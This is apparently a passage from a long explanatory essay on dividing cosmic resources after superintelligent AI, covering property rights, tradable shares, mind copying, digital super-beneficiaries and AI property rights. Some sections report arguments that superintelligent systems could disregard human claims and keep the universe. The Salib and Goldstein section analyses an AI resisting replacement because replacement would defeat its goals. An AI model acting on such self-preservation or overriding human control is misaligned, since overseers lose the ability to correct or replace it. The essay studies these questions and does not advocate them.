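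According to Scanlon, Roemer concluded that principles of justice have to take into account which goods people are dividing, not that everyone should support equal welfare. In *Impartiality, priority, and solidarity in the theory of justice*, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2005) later looked for a compromise between equal incomes, which ignore needs, and equal welfare, which compensates for all of them. Every rule that met their axioms equalized some index of resources and welfare combined. The axioms allow many such indices, so the drafters would still have to choose the weights.

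## What may the holder of a share do with it, and for how long?

Suppose the drafters settle on weights, and the system gives Ana and Ben five galaxies each. Under one version of the rule, Ana may burn her stars for energy, keep Ben's ships out, sell to anyone and leave what remains to her children. Under another, she may live in her galaxies and collect their starlight, but she must let ships pass, she cannot sell or borrow against her share, and everything returns to the pool when she dies. Both versions use the same list of resources and the same unit, so checking the inventory alone would not reveal the difference.

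### Ownership as a bundle of rights

Lawyers have long divided ownership into parts in this way. The legal philosopher A. M. Honoré listed eleven components of full ownership in his essay "Ownership" (1961). An owner may possess the thing, use it, manage it and take the income from it. The owner also has a right to the capital, and so may sell, consume or destroy the thing. Nobody may expropriate it at will, the owner can pass it on at death, and the ownership has no expiry date. Two components are burdens on the owner, who must not use the thing to harm others and can lose it to creditors over unpaid debts. Finally, when a lesser interest such as a lease ends, the rights it covered return to the owner.

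The word "right" is itself ambiguous. Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal scholar, separated four meanings in 1913, and each describes a different relation between two people:

| What Ana has | What follows for Ben | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | He has a duty to her | Ben must keep his ships out of her galaxy |
| A liberty | He has no claim that she refrain | Ana may burn one of her stars |
| A power | She can change his legal position | Ana can transfer a galaxy to Ben |
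| An immunity | He cannot change hers | Ben and his neighbours cannot vote her galaxy away |

A rule that gives Ana "a right to sunlight" could grant any of these. If she has only a liberty to collect it, Ben does not wrong her by placing a larger collector in front of hers.

### Renting out a slice of the Sun

*Splitting the Sun Equally*, the sketch that divides the Sun's output in watts among nine billion people, shows which of these rights its owners would hold. Suppose Ana builds collectors that take in three slices' worth of power. She owns one slice, so she owes nothing for that share of the power. For the other two, a central database matches her with the cheapest unused slices. If one of them is Ben's, Ana gets a bill for the price he has set, $283 in the sketch's example, and her payment goes to him. She has 30 days to pay, a grace period that applies to all market changes because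 dealings between Uranus and Neptune might be slow.

Ben therefore has a liberty to collect one slice's worth of power and a claim to rent when the database matches him with a user. He doesn't own any particular beam of light or any place to put a collector. He can turn Ana away only by asking a rent so high that the database matches her with someone cheaper.

The sketch leaves open whether Ben could choose his tenant. If he could, solar companies might hire only people who rent them their slices at a discount. Letting owners rent only to the anonymous next buyer would prevent this. It would also rule out a commenter's suggestion that people put their slices directly into projects they believe in, such as a colony at Alpha Centauri, because that also requires owners to choose who gets their slices.

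For a long time, Ben would probably earn almost nothing. If collectors use 10 percent of the Sun's output, about 8.1 billion slices have no user, and their owners will undercut one another until the price is close to zero. The price can rise much only when demand approaches the Sun's whole output. Low rent partly answers the worry in the sketch that charging rent too early would hold back solar development that benefits everyone. But the sketch is meant to support people who can no longer earn a living, and they may need the money long before collectors surround the Sun. Owners could form a cartel, or the state could set a minimum price, but either would discourage development.

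Shadows are harder to handle because the scheme charges for watts and not for the lost value of shaded equipment. Suppose Ana places a collector closer to the Sun than Ben's and blocks his light. She pays rent on everything she collects above her own slice. Ben collects nothing, so he can rent out his whole slice, but the collector he built is now useless.

Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed's "Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" (1972) distinguishes three ways to protect an entitlement, all of which could apply here. Under a property rule, Ana may not cast the shadow unless Ben accepts a price for it. Under a liability rule, she may cast it without asking if she pays damages set by a third party. Under an inalienability rule, she may not cast it even if Ben agrees.

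A property rule works well enough while Ana shades only Ben. If her collector shades 10,000 others in each orbit, she needs 10,000 agreements, and the last owner to sign can hold out for nearly all of her profit. A liability rule avoids this, but someone has to calculate the damages. The sketch's heavy fees for shading an inhabited planet amount to a liability rule, so a rich enough company could pay them and leave Earth in the dark. An inalienable claim to daylight looks much safer for inhabited planets.

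The scheme also stops at the edge of the solar system. The sketch leaves the Centauri stars unregulated and describes this as an advantage, since it would encourage people to settle there. The same market could hardly operate between stars, because a bill sent to Alpha Centauri would take more than four years to arrive and the payment would take as long to come back.

### Should people be able to sell their shares?

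Coase's reasoning about trade gives a simple argument for letting people sell. If Ana would accept 2 for a distant galaxy she never intends to visit, and Ben would pay 9, any price in between makes both of them better off. A ban on sales prevents this combined gain of 7. Peterson and colleagues want tradeable rights for a similar reason. They think civilization already serves human preferences reasonably well because voluntary dealings tend to move it towards outcomes that the people involved prefer.

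*Plan A* also allows sales. Its space supplement considers a waiting period before people may sell, although the AI Futures Project team regards even that as somewhat paternalistic. The space governance plan is listed under "Speculative Analysis" on *AI 2040*, the project's website that hosts *Plan A*. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved this material out of the main text because it feared auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

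The LessWrong critic of *Plan A* would ban sales of resources that determine how long people live. Laws already forbid people to sell their organs or sign away their Social Security benefits, and the critic considers a cosmic share similar because selling it means selling part of one's own future. The critic cites Russia as a warning. Ordinary people there received shares of state companies and sold them cheaply, and control passed to a few owners within a decade.

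The history supports only part of that account. From October 1992, Russia issued every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles. Holders could exchange it for shares, put it into an investment fund or sell it for cash. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who advised the government on the programme, describe it in *Privatizing Russia* (1995). People did sell cheaply. Prices at the voucher auctions implied that all of Russian industry was worth less than 12 billion dollars, about as much as one large American company.

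But much of the concentration had causes that a ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped. Most firms chose a scheme that let managers and workers buy 51 percent of the voting shares on easy terms, and insiders ended up with about two thirds of the average company. Several of the largest fortunes owed more to a separate programme in 1995, in which the government pledged stakes in twelve companies to banks in return for loans that it never repaid.

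Czechoslovakia is a better test of the critic's remedy, because its citizens could not sell their voucher points to one another. They could assign the points to investment funds, and in the first wave, in 1992, they assigned more than 70 percent of them. A small number of large funds gained control of much of what the state was selling, even though people had kept their claims and given up only the power to manage them.

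Russians also had a reason to sell quickly, because prices rose about 26-fold in 1992 and many families needed cash. In *Plan A*, each person's annual dividend rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices, according to *Introducing Plan A*. People with that income would not have to sell a galaxy to buy food, but they might still sell one for far too little because they would have no idea what it was worth.

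A ban on sales also has to cover transactions that have the same effect as a sale. The critic mentions thousand-year leases, but much shorter ones would be enough. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a constant rent paid for 100 years is worth more than 99 percent as much as the same rent paid forever, and 30 years' rent is worth 77 percent as much. Ana could also keep her galaxy, burn every star in it and sell the energy. The critic suggests that people who don't want to travel could mine their share and send the output home. If they may mine all of it, a buyer can acquire everything of value in the galaxy without owning it. An effective ban would have to restrict consumption as well, which would interfere with owners who only want to use what they have.

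Peterson and colleagues' compromise, gradual release from a trust, protects inexperienced owners only if they cannot sell the later payments in advance. Americans who win lawsuits sometimes receive their money over many years for the same reason, and some companies buy these future payments for a smaller sum today. Since 2002, federal law has heavily taxed the buyers unless a court approves the sale. A cosmic trust would need some equivalent of that court, able to review billions of requests.

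### One division, tranches or shells

If a trust releases shares gradually, everyone's total is still fixed on the first day. The alternatives in the dispute over *Plan A* leave later totals open. The *Plan A* supplement would allocate a tenth now, a tenth in a century, and a tenth in a millennium, while the critic would allocate in shells of 1,000 light-years. The two proposals differ enormously in how much they give away at the start.

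The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. If the first shell is everything within 1,000 light-years, then shell n lies between 1,000(n − 1) and 1,000n light-years away, and its volume is proportional to

n³ − (n − 1)³ = 3n² − 3n + 1.

The first three shells therefore have volumes in the ratio 1 to 7 to 19. Someone who took part only in the first round would have a say over one twenty-seventh of what the first three rounds distribute. The first shell is about one part in 4.5 × 10^21 of the volume of the affectable universe, which extends 16.5 billion light-years. The first tenth of the affectable universe is 4.5 × 10^20 times larger than the first shell.

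A shell's volume is a poor guide to its contents, though. Most of our galaxy's stars lie in a disc, so once the shells reach well beyond the disc's thickness, the number of stars in each grows more slowly than volume, roughly like the areas of equally wide rings on a target, which go up as 1, 3, 5. Outside the galaxy, most shells are almost empty. The nearest large galaxy would come up in about the 2,500th round, 250,000 years from now if the rounds were a century apart. Tenths avoid this unevenness, but somebody has to define what they are tenths of and know the total.

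The main advantage of waiting is that people can correct mistakes between rounds. The critic acknowledges that those who use early shares to enhance themselves would have an advantage in later competitions, and that the rules would need some adjustment for this. Waiting also puts resources out of reach as the universe expands. If each delay in the supplement's schedule is ten times as long as the one before, the ninth tenth is given out after a billion years, when about a sixth of the affectable volume will be unreachable. If earlier rounds had given out the nearest regions first, the last two tenths would have lost most of what they contained.

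Resources also need guarding before anyone owns them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a single country or company could use a temporary technological lead to seize unowned resources within the solar system. So a plan to divide space later only works if some authority can stop anyone from taking it now. That authority must be strong enough to resist the most advanced country on Earth and willing to give the resources away when they are due to be divided.

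A different way to stay flexible is to distribute everything now but make the claims expire. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends expiry dates for institutions, and drafters could give shares expiry dates too. But Ben might not start a project that takes 1,000 years if his claim came up for renewal every 50 years.

### What happens when physics changes?

The discovery of fission would have made Ben's uranium deposit far more valuable than Ana's coalfield, so a rule has to specify who benefits from such a windfall.

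Contracts are incomplete because nobody can write down in advance everything that might happen. "The Costs and Benefits of Ownership" (Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, 1986) defines the owner of an asset as the person who decides on all the uses that the contract doesn't mention, a right called residual control. If Ben has residual control, he may split the uranium and keep the proceeds. If his share permits only listed uses, such as colouring glass, then whoever holds the rest of the rights, perhaps a common fund, decides about fission.

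The United States chose something close to the common fund. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and promised compensation to anyone who already had some. Private companies could not own it until 1964. Uranium ore stayed in private hands, but its owners could sell it only under licence. Nuclear fission is one of the few discoveries that made a nearly worthless substance extremely valuable, and it led a government with strong property laws to rewrite them within eight years.

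Having to share a windfall can discourage people from looking for one. Suppose it would cost Ben 30 to find a new use for a rock, and the use would be worth 50. If he keeps everything, he gains 20. If the rule makes him give half of the 50 to Ana, he receives only 25 after spending 30, so he doesn't bother, and neither of them gains anything. The rule could repay his costs first and then split the remaining 20, but that would give him a reason to exaggerate his costs. This argument for leaving windfalls with owners is weaker if a superintelligent system does most of the research whether or not Ben pays for it, because his reward would then be mostly luck.

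Fission changed what people could do with uranium. A new theory can go further and show that the thing a deed describes does not exist. In 1880, most physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous ether. Suppose a rule from that year had given Ana a cubic mile of ether. Physicists abandoned the idea after Einstein's work of 1905, and a system applying the rule would have had to decide whether Ana owned a volume of space, the radio waves passing through it, or nothing.

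Peter de Blanc examined this kind of problem for artificial agents in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is its model of the states that the world can be in. If its goals refer to states in one model and it then switches to a better model, those goals may no longer have a definite meaning. De Blanc suggested translating them. The agent looks for a correspondence that makes the old and new states behave as similarly as possible, so that the same actions have matching results. Write ψ(s₁|s₂) for the weight with which a new state s₂ corresponds to an old state s₁, where the weights for each new state add up to 1. The agent can then give the new state the utility

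U₂(s₂) = Σ ψ(s₁|s₂) × U₁(s₁),

summing over all the old states. If a new state corresponds 70 percent to an old one worth 10 and 30 percent to an old one worth 0, its utility is 7.

For Ana's ether, this approach might well select electromagnetic waves, since they do what physicists had thought waves in the ether did. Ana would then own the radio spectrum over a cubic mile, which nobody in 1880 had meant to give her. The translation is designed to preserve how the old model behaved, and it doesn't account for why the drafters wanted to divide the ether. De Blanc proposed it as one possible approach for an agent interpreting its own goals. With rival claimants, each choice of ψ would move property from one person to another, and Ana's and Ben's advisers would argue for different choices.

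In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared the goals that designers write for AI systems to incomplete contracts. They pointed out that human contracts work despite their gaps because courts, customs and shared expectations supply the missing terms. An allocation rule probably needs something similar for cases where physicists discard the theory that defined a share, as they did with the ether. A procedure for deciding who then gets what would be more useful than an attempt to list every theory that might be discarded.

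### Would anyone honour the claims?

All of these designs assume that some power will respect the shares. Simon Lermen attacks that assumption in *On Owning Galaxies* (January 2026). He ridicules the idea that shares in OpenAI will soon buy moons and galaxies while an unlucky underclass makes do with "mere continents or major planets". He argues that superintelligent systems would have no reason to uphold human property law. He asks readers to imagine being such a system and deciding whether to keep the universe or give it to a less capable species that might later replace them.

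One reply was that the systems might be aligned roughly as companies attempt today, following a published specification that requires them to serve their users and obey the law. Changing the specification secretly would require the cooperation of many people, and most of those with influence over it are rich or powerful under the present order. Money and ownership could then survive simply because nobody had an opportunity to replace them. Lermen answered that companies wrote these specifications for chatbots, and that training a model to comply with one is far from making it want to comply. He also noted that under OpenAI's version, models should not act as enforcers of the law, which makes it a weak basis for expecting them to protect anyone's ownership of a galaxy.

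Lermen is right that a deed offers no protection against a system that ignores deeds. The same is true of tradable claims, inalienable claims and every other way of dividing resources, so the objection gives no reason to prefer one definition of a share over another and is mainly a reason to solve alignment first.

Even obedient AI might not make owners safe, because it would also obey governments. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that states which respect property have prospered because wealth depended on people's work, and people don't work hard if they expect the state to take the results. A state that seized AI-run companies would not have this problem, because the machines would keep working. The state would also have the weapons, since states don't let companies own nuclear arms and, according to the essay, would probably be just as strict about autonomous weapons.

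LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more hopeful and defends keeping liberal institutions. Marx saw real dangers in industrialization, including falling wages and the concentration of capital and power, and concluded that capitalism had to go. Wages have since risen far above their level in his time, and power has become more widely dispersed. LawAI credits the institutions Marx wanted to replace, arguing that property and contract produced growth while democratic government prevented the worst outcomes. The comparison is a useful warning against extrapolating a trend into a catastrophe. But throughout that period, workers could strike, and governments needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. We can't tell from this history whether the same institutions would hold if machines supplied the labour, the revenue and the armies.

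A court on Earth cannot stop a theft in another galaxy. Forethought proposed in August 2026 that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". The nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anyone in the colony, and would let new probes leave only if they carried a copy of it. It would prevent settlers from seizing other people's territory, endangering the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Settlers could ask it to enforce their contracts, and it would accept changes to its code from legitimate authorities.

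Forethought acknowledges serious drawbacks. A bad code could become permanent, and a flaw shared by every copy would put all the colonies at risk at once. Using several designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was defective. The nightwatchman would also have to watch its colony closely, perhaps monitoring every large industrial site. Forethought would probably oppose the idea unless people could be highly confident that the nightwatchman would enforce only a narrow code. That condition favours shares that have simple boundaries and can be freely transferred, because a nightwatchman enforcing a ban on sales would have to read private agreements and decide which were disguised leases.

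## Who holds the claims?

A nightwatchman that enforces property boundaries needs a list of owners. Drafters can get this list badly wrong even when the boundaries are clear. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had agreed on a treaty line dividing the non-Christian world between them. They had no maps of the new lands, only accounts of a single voyage to the Caribbean. The treaty named two owners and exempted territory under Christian monarchs, but it gave no claim to the people already living in the Americas. *Carving Up the Future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that today's powers could settle the long-term future as quickly and with as little knowledge.

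People drafting a rule for dividing cosmic resources could give claims to those who already hold wealth or power, everyone now alive, states, future people, or all beings with moral status (those whose interests matter for their own sake).

### The main candidates

LawAI defends clear, individual, medium-sized property rights, even if they go to whoever seizes a resource first. It argues that common ownership weakens the incentive to put resources to use, and that dividing resources among billions of people makes them expensive to recombine because any one owner can hold out for a better price. Early advantages also fade. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Hoarding a resource also encourages other people to invent substitutes.

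That last point is weaker for galaxies than for oil. Coal, gas and uranium can replace oil as a source of energy, but they all supply negentropy, which has no substitute. Competition between owners also does little for someone who starts with nothing. LawAI relies on taxes and transfers to help such people, so its proposal needs a government that can tax whoever seized the galaxies.

States are obvious claimants because they are likely to negotiate the agreement. *Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, begins with a deal between the United States and China. Both countries have a reason to promise to share before they know who will lead. Suppose a government values resources in proportion to their square root. A guaranteed fifth of all resources is then worth 45 percent as much to it as having them all, while a 20 percent chance of having them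 all is worth only 20 percent as much. Once a country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

Giving states shares in proportion to population would avoid the result of the radio conference, where small nations received as much as large ones. But the government would hold the share, and its citizens might receive none of it. If the agreement were permanent and enforceable, a dictator could rule over everyone later born in that country's part of space. Giving shares directly to citizens would prevent this, but then the citizens would be the claimants and the state would mainly keep the register.

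Future people are harder to include. LawAI notes that the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have raised, without endorsing, equal allocation among all present and future people. An equal share would be R/N, where R is the total stock of resources and N is the number of people who will ever live. But N depends on how people use their shares. If they keep reproducing until each person has only the minimum needed to live, r, then N approaches R/r and the equal share approaches r. Equal shares could therefore provide only enough to survive, unless the rule also limits reproduction.

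A rule that covers all beings with moral status needs a test for moral status. The bans on torture and slavery in the space supplement to *Plan A* raise a similar difficulty. The AI Futures Project accepts that advanced AI might have to reflect for some time to find the bans' precise limits, which depend on questions such as what exactly a negative experience is. It may be reasonable to ask a superintelligent system for help with the test. But if its answer also settled who gets a share, the system would be choosing the claimants, and it might be one of them.

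### Hubinger's four options

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, has considered how humanity should divide its resources if the transition to superintelligent AI goes well. He thinks the right answer is essentially to ask an aligned system. He still compares four options, because people who expect a particular division will start acting on it now:

- Divide resources in proportion to control of present resources, such as AI systems. This is roughly what happens by default if profits keep flowing to the owners of AI.
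- Divide them equally among all humans now alive.
- Let aligned AI use them wherever they do the most good, with no special preference for existing people.
- Divide them in proportion to the social value that people created in the past, as judged afterwards.

Hubinger thinks that rewarding present control would be a moral catastrophe if the owners did nothing good with what they got. He has a similar objection to equal shares, which would make the present generation oligarchs over everyone born later and could lock in its values. If past benefactors were rewarded instead, they might not go on doing good. He would prefer some combination of equal shares and rewards for past benefactors.

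One commenter, who was not a utilitarian, defended equal shares for people now alive and saw no reason why they should give up their own aims for total welfare. The commenter argued that utilitarians should use their own shares to pursue utilitarian aims, and that demanding contributions from others would give those people a reason to stop cooperating. Somebody replied that people who didn't know whether they would be born early or late would never agree to give everything to the early ones. The commenter declined to reason from that position of ignorance, because later people might differ systematically from earlier ones, for instance through modification. The commenter added that if there were a sound argument for giving future people more, a superintelligent system acting for the commenter would find it and act on it.

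This is a fair answer to the demand for generosity, but not to the charge of oligarchy. Ana could follow her adviser's excellent arguments and endow a thousand children, while Ben could ignore his adviser's and raise a thousand who own nothing. Ben's children would depend on him for everything and would never have had a chance to bargain. Equal shares for the living would be easier to defend if the rule also required people to endow anyone they create.

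Letting AI decide raises the question of whose wishes it should follow. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would start from all humans and do what they would want if they knew more and thought longer. In the discussion of *Superintelligent AI Is Necessary for an Amazing Future*, one participant predicted that starting from only their own brain would give the same answer, because their selfish desires would be satisfied almost immediately, leaving the rest of the universe for the welfare of other minds. That may be true of people who want comfort, but someone who wants to live as long as physics allows could use any number of galaxies.

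### How an expected rule changes behaviour

Hubinger argues that if people expect to receive resources in proportion to the AI they control, they will try to control more of it and spend less on aligning it. If they expect equal shares, they may try to spread their ideals and have many like-minded children. The defender of equal shares thought there was too little time left for these efforts to matter. This is plausible for human children, who take decades to raise, but much less plausible for digital minds.

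Hubinger thinks rewarding past contributions would create the best incentives. *Plan A*'s epilogue includes a modest version, which reserves a tenth of resources for people who behaved altruistically. The main objection is that such a reward encourages reckless gambles, because nobody can be rewarded or penalized if everyone is dead.

Suppose Ana can attempt a risky project that has a 10 percent chance of saving the world and otherwise kills everyone. If she stays out of the way, Ben has a 15 percent chance of saving it. Everyone else should want her to leave it to Ben. But if the saviour's share is S and an ordinary share is s, Ana expects 0.10 × S from trying and 0.15 × s from leaving it to Ben. If she is selfish, she will try whenever S is more than one and a half times s.

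A cap on rewards would help, but if the two chances were 14 and 15 percent, the cap would have to be only 7 percent above an ordinary share. Few people would make a large sacrifice for such a small bonus. Punishing people who gamble with the world would give stronger incentives, but the commenter who raised the objection saw that this reasoning leads toward creating a hell for the reckless, and looked for something milder.

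Another suggestion was to give everyone one unit of influence and reduce it according to the fraction of possible histories that their actions destroy. This fails when Ana is unsure whether her plan works at all. If there is an 80 percent chance that it fails in nearly every history and a 20 percent chance that it succeeds in nearly every one, Ana's survival is strong evidence that the plan was sound, so she would keep almost her whole unit. To avoid this, the rule would have to judge her by what she had reason to believe when she acted. That would require a reliable record of her evidence and a way to deal with people who avoided learning the odds.

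Promising a reward also raises a commitment problem. Once the danger has passed, granting the reward cannot change what anyone did. The promise affects behaviour now only if people expect a future authority to keep it anyway.

### Counting minds that can be copied

Ten people agree to divide everything equally, so each would get 10 percent. Before the division, one of them makes 90 copies of herself. The group now has 100 members, so she and her copies control 91 percent, and each of the other nine people falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. In general, a member of a group of n who makes k copies controls (1 + k)/(n + k) of the total.

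To control half of a pool divided among 8 billion people, she would need almost 8 billion copies. If the number of copies doubled every day, she would have enough in 33 days, though running them would take a great deal of hardware.

A smaller attack would be harder to notice. *Splitting the Sun Equally* describes a person who buys computing power, runs a million copies, manipulates the market in the new, smaller slices of sunlight, and then archives all but one of the copies. With nine billion original claimants, the million copies would hold claims to about 4 × 10^22 watts, two billion times what humanity uses today, while everyone else would lose only about one part in 9,000. If archived minds kept their claims, the attacker would only need to store the copies. If the claims lapsed, the copies could lease their slices to the original before being archived.

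### Repairs and how to evade them

A fixed date like Drexler's stops people from gaining by copying themselves after the count, but encourages them to do it beforehand. The drafters could prevent this by choosing a date in the past, before anyone could copy a mind. They would still have to decide whether a frozen embryo or a cryonically preserved body was alive on that date, and someone would try to forge the records. The bigger problem is that every digital mind created later would start with nothing, even if there was nothing wrong with creating it.

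Copies could instead share one claim. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests a similar rule for elections, under which a person who makes duplicates might have to share their voting power with them. In the group of ten, the 91 versions of one person would then hold 10 percent between them, or about 0.11 percent each.

The rule has to define when two minds are the same person. Suppose it counts them as one person if they differ by no more than 1 percent. Ana makes a copy that differs from her by 1 percent, then a copy of the copy with another 1 percent changed, and so on. After a hundred steps, the last mind may have nothing in common with her, although every neighbouring pair counts as one person. If the system treats the whole chain as one claimant, a similar chain of minds from Ana to Ben would merge their claims as well. If it breaks the chain somewhere,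 Ana can make copies just beyond the break, and they will count as different people from her.

The drafters could assign claims by ancestry instead of measuring similarity. Every mind derived from Ana would share her claim, however much it had changed, so splitting a mind would divide its claim and merging two minds would combine their claims. Partial merging would still cause trouble. If Ana absorbs half of Ben's memories while Ben carries on as before, the drafters must decide whether any of his claim moves to her. If it does, she can take his property by copying his memories. Somebody could also steal a scan of Ana and run 999 copies of it, leaving her with a thousandth of her share. Exempting stolen copies would protect her, but then people would arrange to have their own scans stolen.

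Requiring creators to endow the minds they create also keeps new copies from drawing on the common pool. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to making prospective parents post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. The drafters must then define "creator", which is difficult when a company has trained an AI on the writing of a billion people. They must also say how large an endowment is adequate. A loyal copy could hand its endowment back to Ana, who would use it to endow the next copy, leaving the public to support both copies. To prevent this, the rule would have to restrict gifts, which are as easy to disguise as sales.

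The drafters could also count how long each mind runs. This limits what Ana can gain from copies that exist for a single day, but they need to choose which clock to use. A digital mind on faster hardware can live through more subjective time per calendar year, and a mind on slower hardware through less. Suppose that running a mind a thousand times faster takes about a thousand times the hardware:

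| What Ana runs for a year | Hardware needed | Claims by calendar time | Claims by subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mind at normal speed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 copies at a thousandth of normal speed | About 1, plus storage | 1,000 | 1 |
| One mind at 1,000 times normal speed | About 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Measuring by calendar time lets Ana multiply her claim by running many slow copies. Measuring by subjective time prevents that but gives her a share proportional to her computing power. The result would resemble Hubinger's first option, in which those who already control the most resources receive the most.

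LawAI has proposed other ways to stop AI voters from swamping elections. AIs built to obey one person might get no vote, because their votes would only duplicate that person's. AIs with their own aims might be limited to a fixed fraction of the total. The law could also restrict AI reproduction or require random variation in the political views of new minds. A similar cap on resources would reserve one pool for humans, so digital minds that copied themselves would reduce only one another's shares. But if Ana uploaded her mind to a computer, the rule would have to assign her to a pool. If she kept her human claim, copying would threaten the human pool again, and if she lost it, she would be heavily penalized for changing bodies.

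### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Even a perfect count of minds would leave open whether each should get the same amount. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. A super-patient has superhuman moral status, so its interests count for more even when they are no stronger. The possibility of super-patients is more controversial, and Shulman and Bostrom's paper mainly discusses super-beneficiaries.

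"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine routes by which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. The simplest is reproduction. People can copy software as fast as they can build hardware to run it, so digital minds could outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. If their owners kept replacing old versions with more productive ones, most of these minds might die young. Each could then have a strong claim to resources that would extend its life.

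Digital minds could need fewer resources than humans, since they don't need food or housing and don't suffer from disease or ageing. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also run faster. Shulman and Bostrom think speeds thousands of times greater than a human's are likely, given enough hardware, so one calendar year could contain thousands of subjective years. At moderate speeds, resource use might rise only in proportion to speed. Running faster would be less of an advantage if negentropy were scarce, because, as Bennett and colleagues point out, faster thinking uses more of it per step.

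Engineered minds could also get more pleasure than humans do, in two ways. Human enjoyment is brief because we evolved to stop being hungry after a meal and to get bored with repetition. Designers could leave out those limits, so that a mind spent far more of its time enjoying itself. They might also create pleasures more intense than any human has felt. Shulman and Bostrom note that an animal can lose all its remaining chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, but can't gain nearly as much in the same time. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, an imbalance that engineered minds wouldn't need to have.

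If well-being is getting what one wants, designers could create minds that are very easy to satisfy. Such a mind might want only that at least fourteen stars exist or that somebody presses a red button once. Designers might also try to create minds with extremely strong preferences, but comparing strength between minds requires a common scale. Giving every agent equal weight would count a thermostat as much as a person, while weighting agents by bargaining power would favour the powerful.

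Some philosophers think well-being also includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, and digital minds could have more of these than any human. The last route is to change the size of minds. If well-being grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most well-being from the same resources, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds would. It would be a coincidence if human-sized minds produced the most.

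How much these routes matter depends on the allocation rule. Under equal shares, only reproduction gives digital minds a larger total. A rule that maximizes total well-being would give nearly everything to super-beneficiaries. A rule that equalizes well-being would give an easily satisfied mind almost nothing. In Roemer's example, Bob likewise gets more corn because he enjoys it less.

Rejecting utilitarianism wouldn't remove the conflict. Suppose a government pays everyone, including digital minds, the same basic income. If digital minds multiply quickly enough, the payment will fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead pays according to how much each recipient would benefit, it might give a digital mind another year of life rather than give a human another day.

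### Terms for living together

Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01 percent and super-beneficiaries the rest. A utilitarian who cared only about total well-being would consider the third option about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might consider it more than 90 percent as good as keeping everything themselves, because there would be so many resources in total.

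*A Map of the Universe* gives a figure of 250 billion stars per person. Under the compromise, each human would still get 25 million, enough to satisfy almost any wish for comfort. But a person who values resources in direct proportion to their quantity, because they want as many years of thought as possible, would see the compromise as a loss of 99.99 percent.

Such an agreement would be difficult to keep once humans were a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it and to pass the same norms on to the minds they design. They ask whether shaping minds to consent in this way would be wrong, as many people think it would be to engineer a child's desires. They see two differences. A digital mind may have no natural default, so its designers have to choose some set of desires. It might also be possible to add respect for humans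 without creating the inner conflict that a manipulated child might feel. This is a reasonable defence of choosing a mind's desires, but the choice gives designers great power because it lets them decide which agreement the majority will uphold.

Shulman and Bostrom test whether a rule is fair by asking whether people would accept it for themselves. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, societies would surely limit how often they did it. Similar limits on reproduction by digital minds would therefore not necessarily be unfair discrimination. The same test counts against a rule that gives an exact emulation of a human brain less than the human merely because the emulation runs on silicon.

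### Should AI systems own property?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), who also wrote LawAI's *Liberalism Forever*, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Their argument concerns systems that are at least as capable as humans, have different goals from ours, and are now legally the property of companies. It doesn't depend on whether AIs can suffer.

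Suppose an AI shares 40 percent of its owner's goals. The owner would rather replace it with one that shares 80 percent, and the AI has a reason to resist because it couldn't achieve its goals if it were replaced. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked.

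Trade could help keep the peace, as in this made-up example. Suppose each side gets 3 if both are peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade adds 2 to what each side gets when both are peaceful, each gets 5 from peace, which is more than the 4 from a surprise attack. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so each side must also expect the other to remain peaceful.

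Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down would work less well. It makes one side better off mostly at the other's expense, and humans couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AIs became more capable. The two sides also couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. For example, people might offer computing power in return for a cancer cure. Billions of such deals would give both sides something to lose. The law already lets corporations own property and make contracts, even though they aren't human and may have goals we don't share.

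These rights would let AIs own resources but wouldn't automatically give them a claim in the initial division. A corporation can buy land without receiving a citizen's share of public wealth. An AI could start with nothing, earn money by working and buy resources from Ana if her share were transferable.

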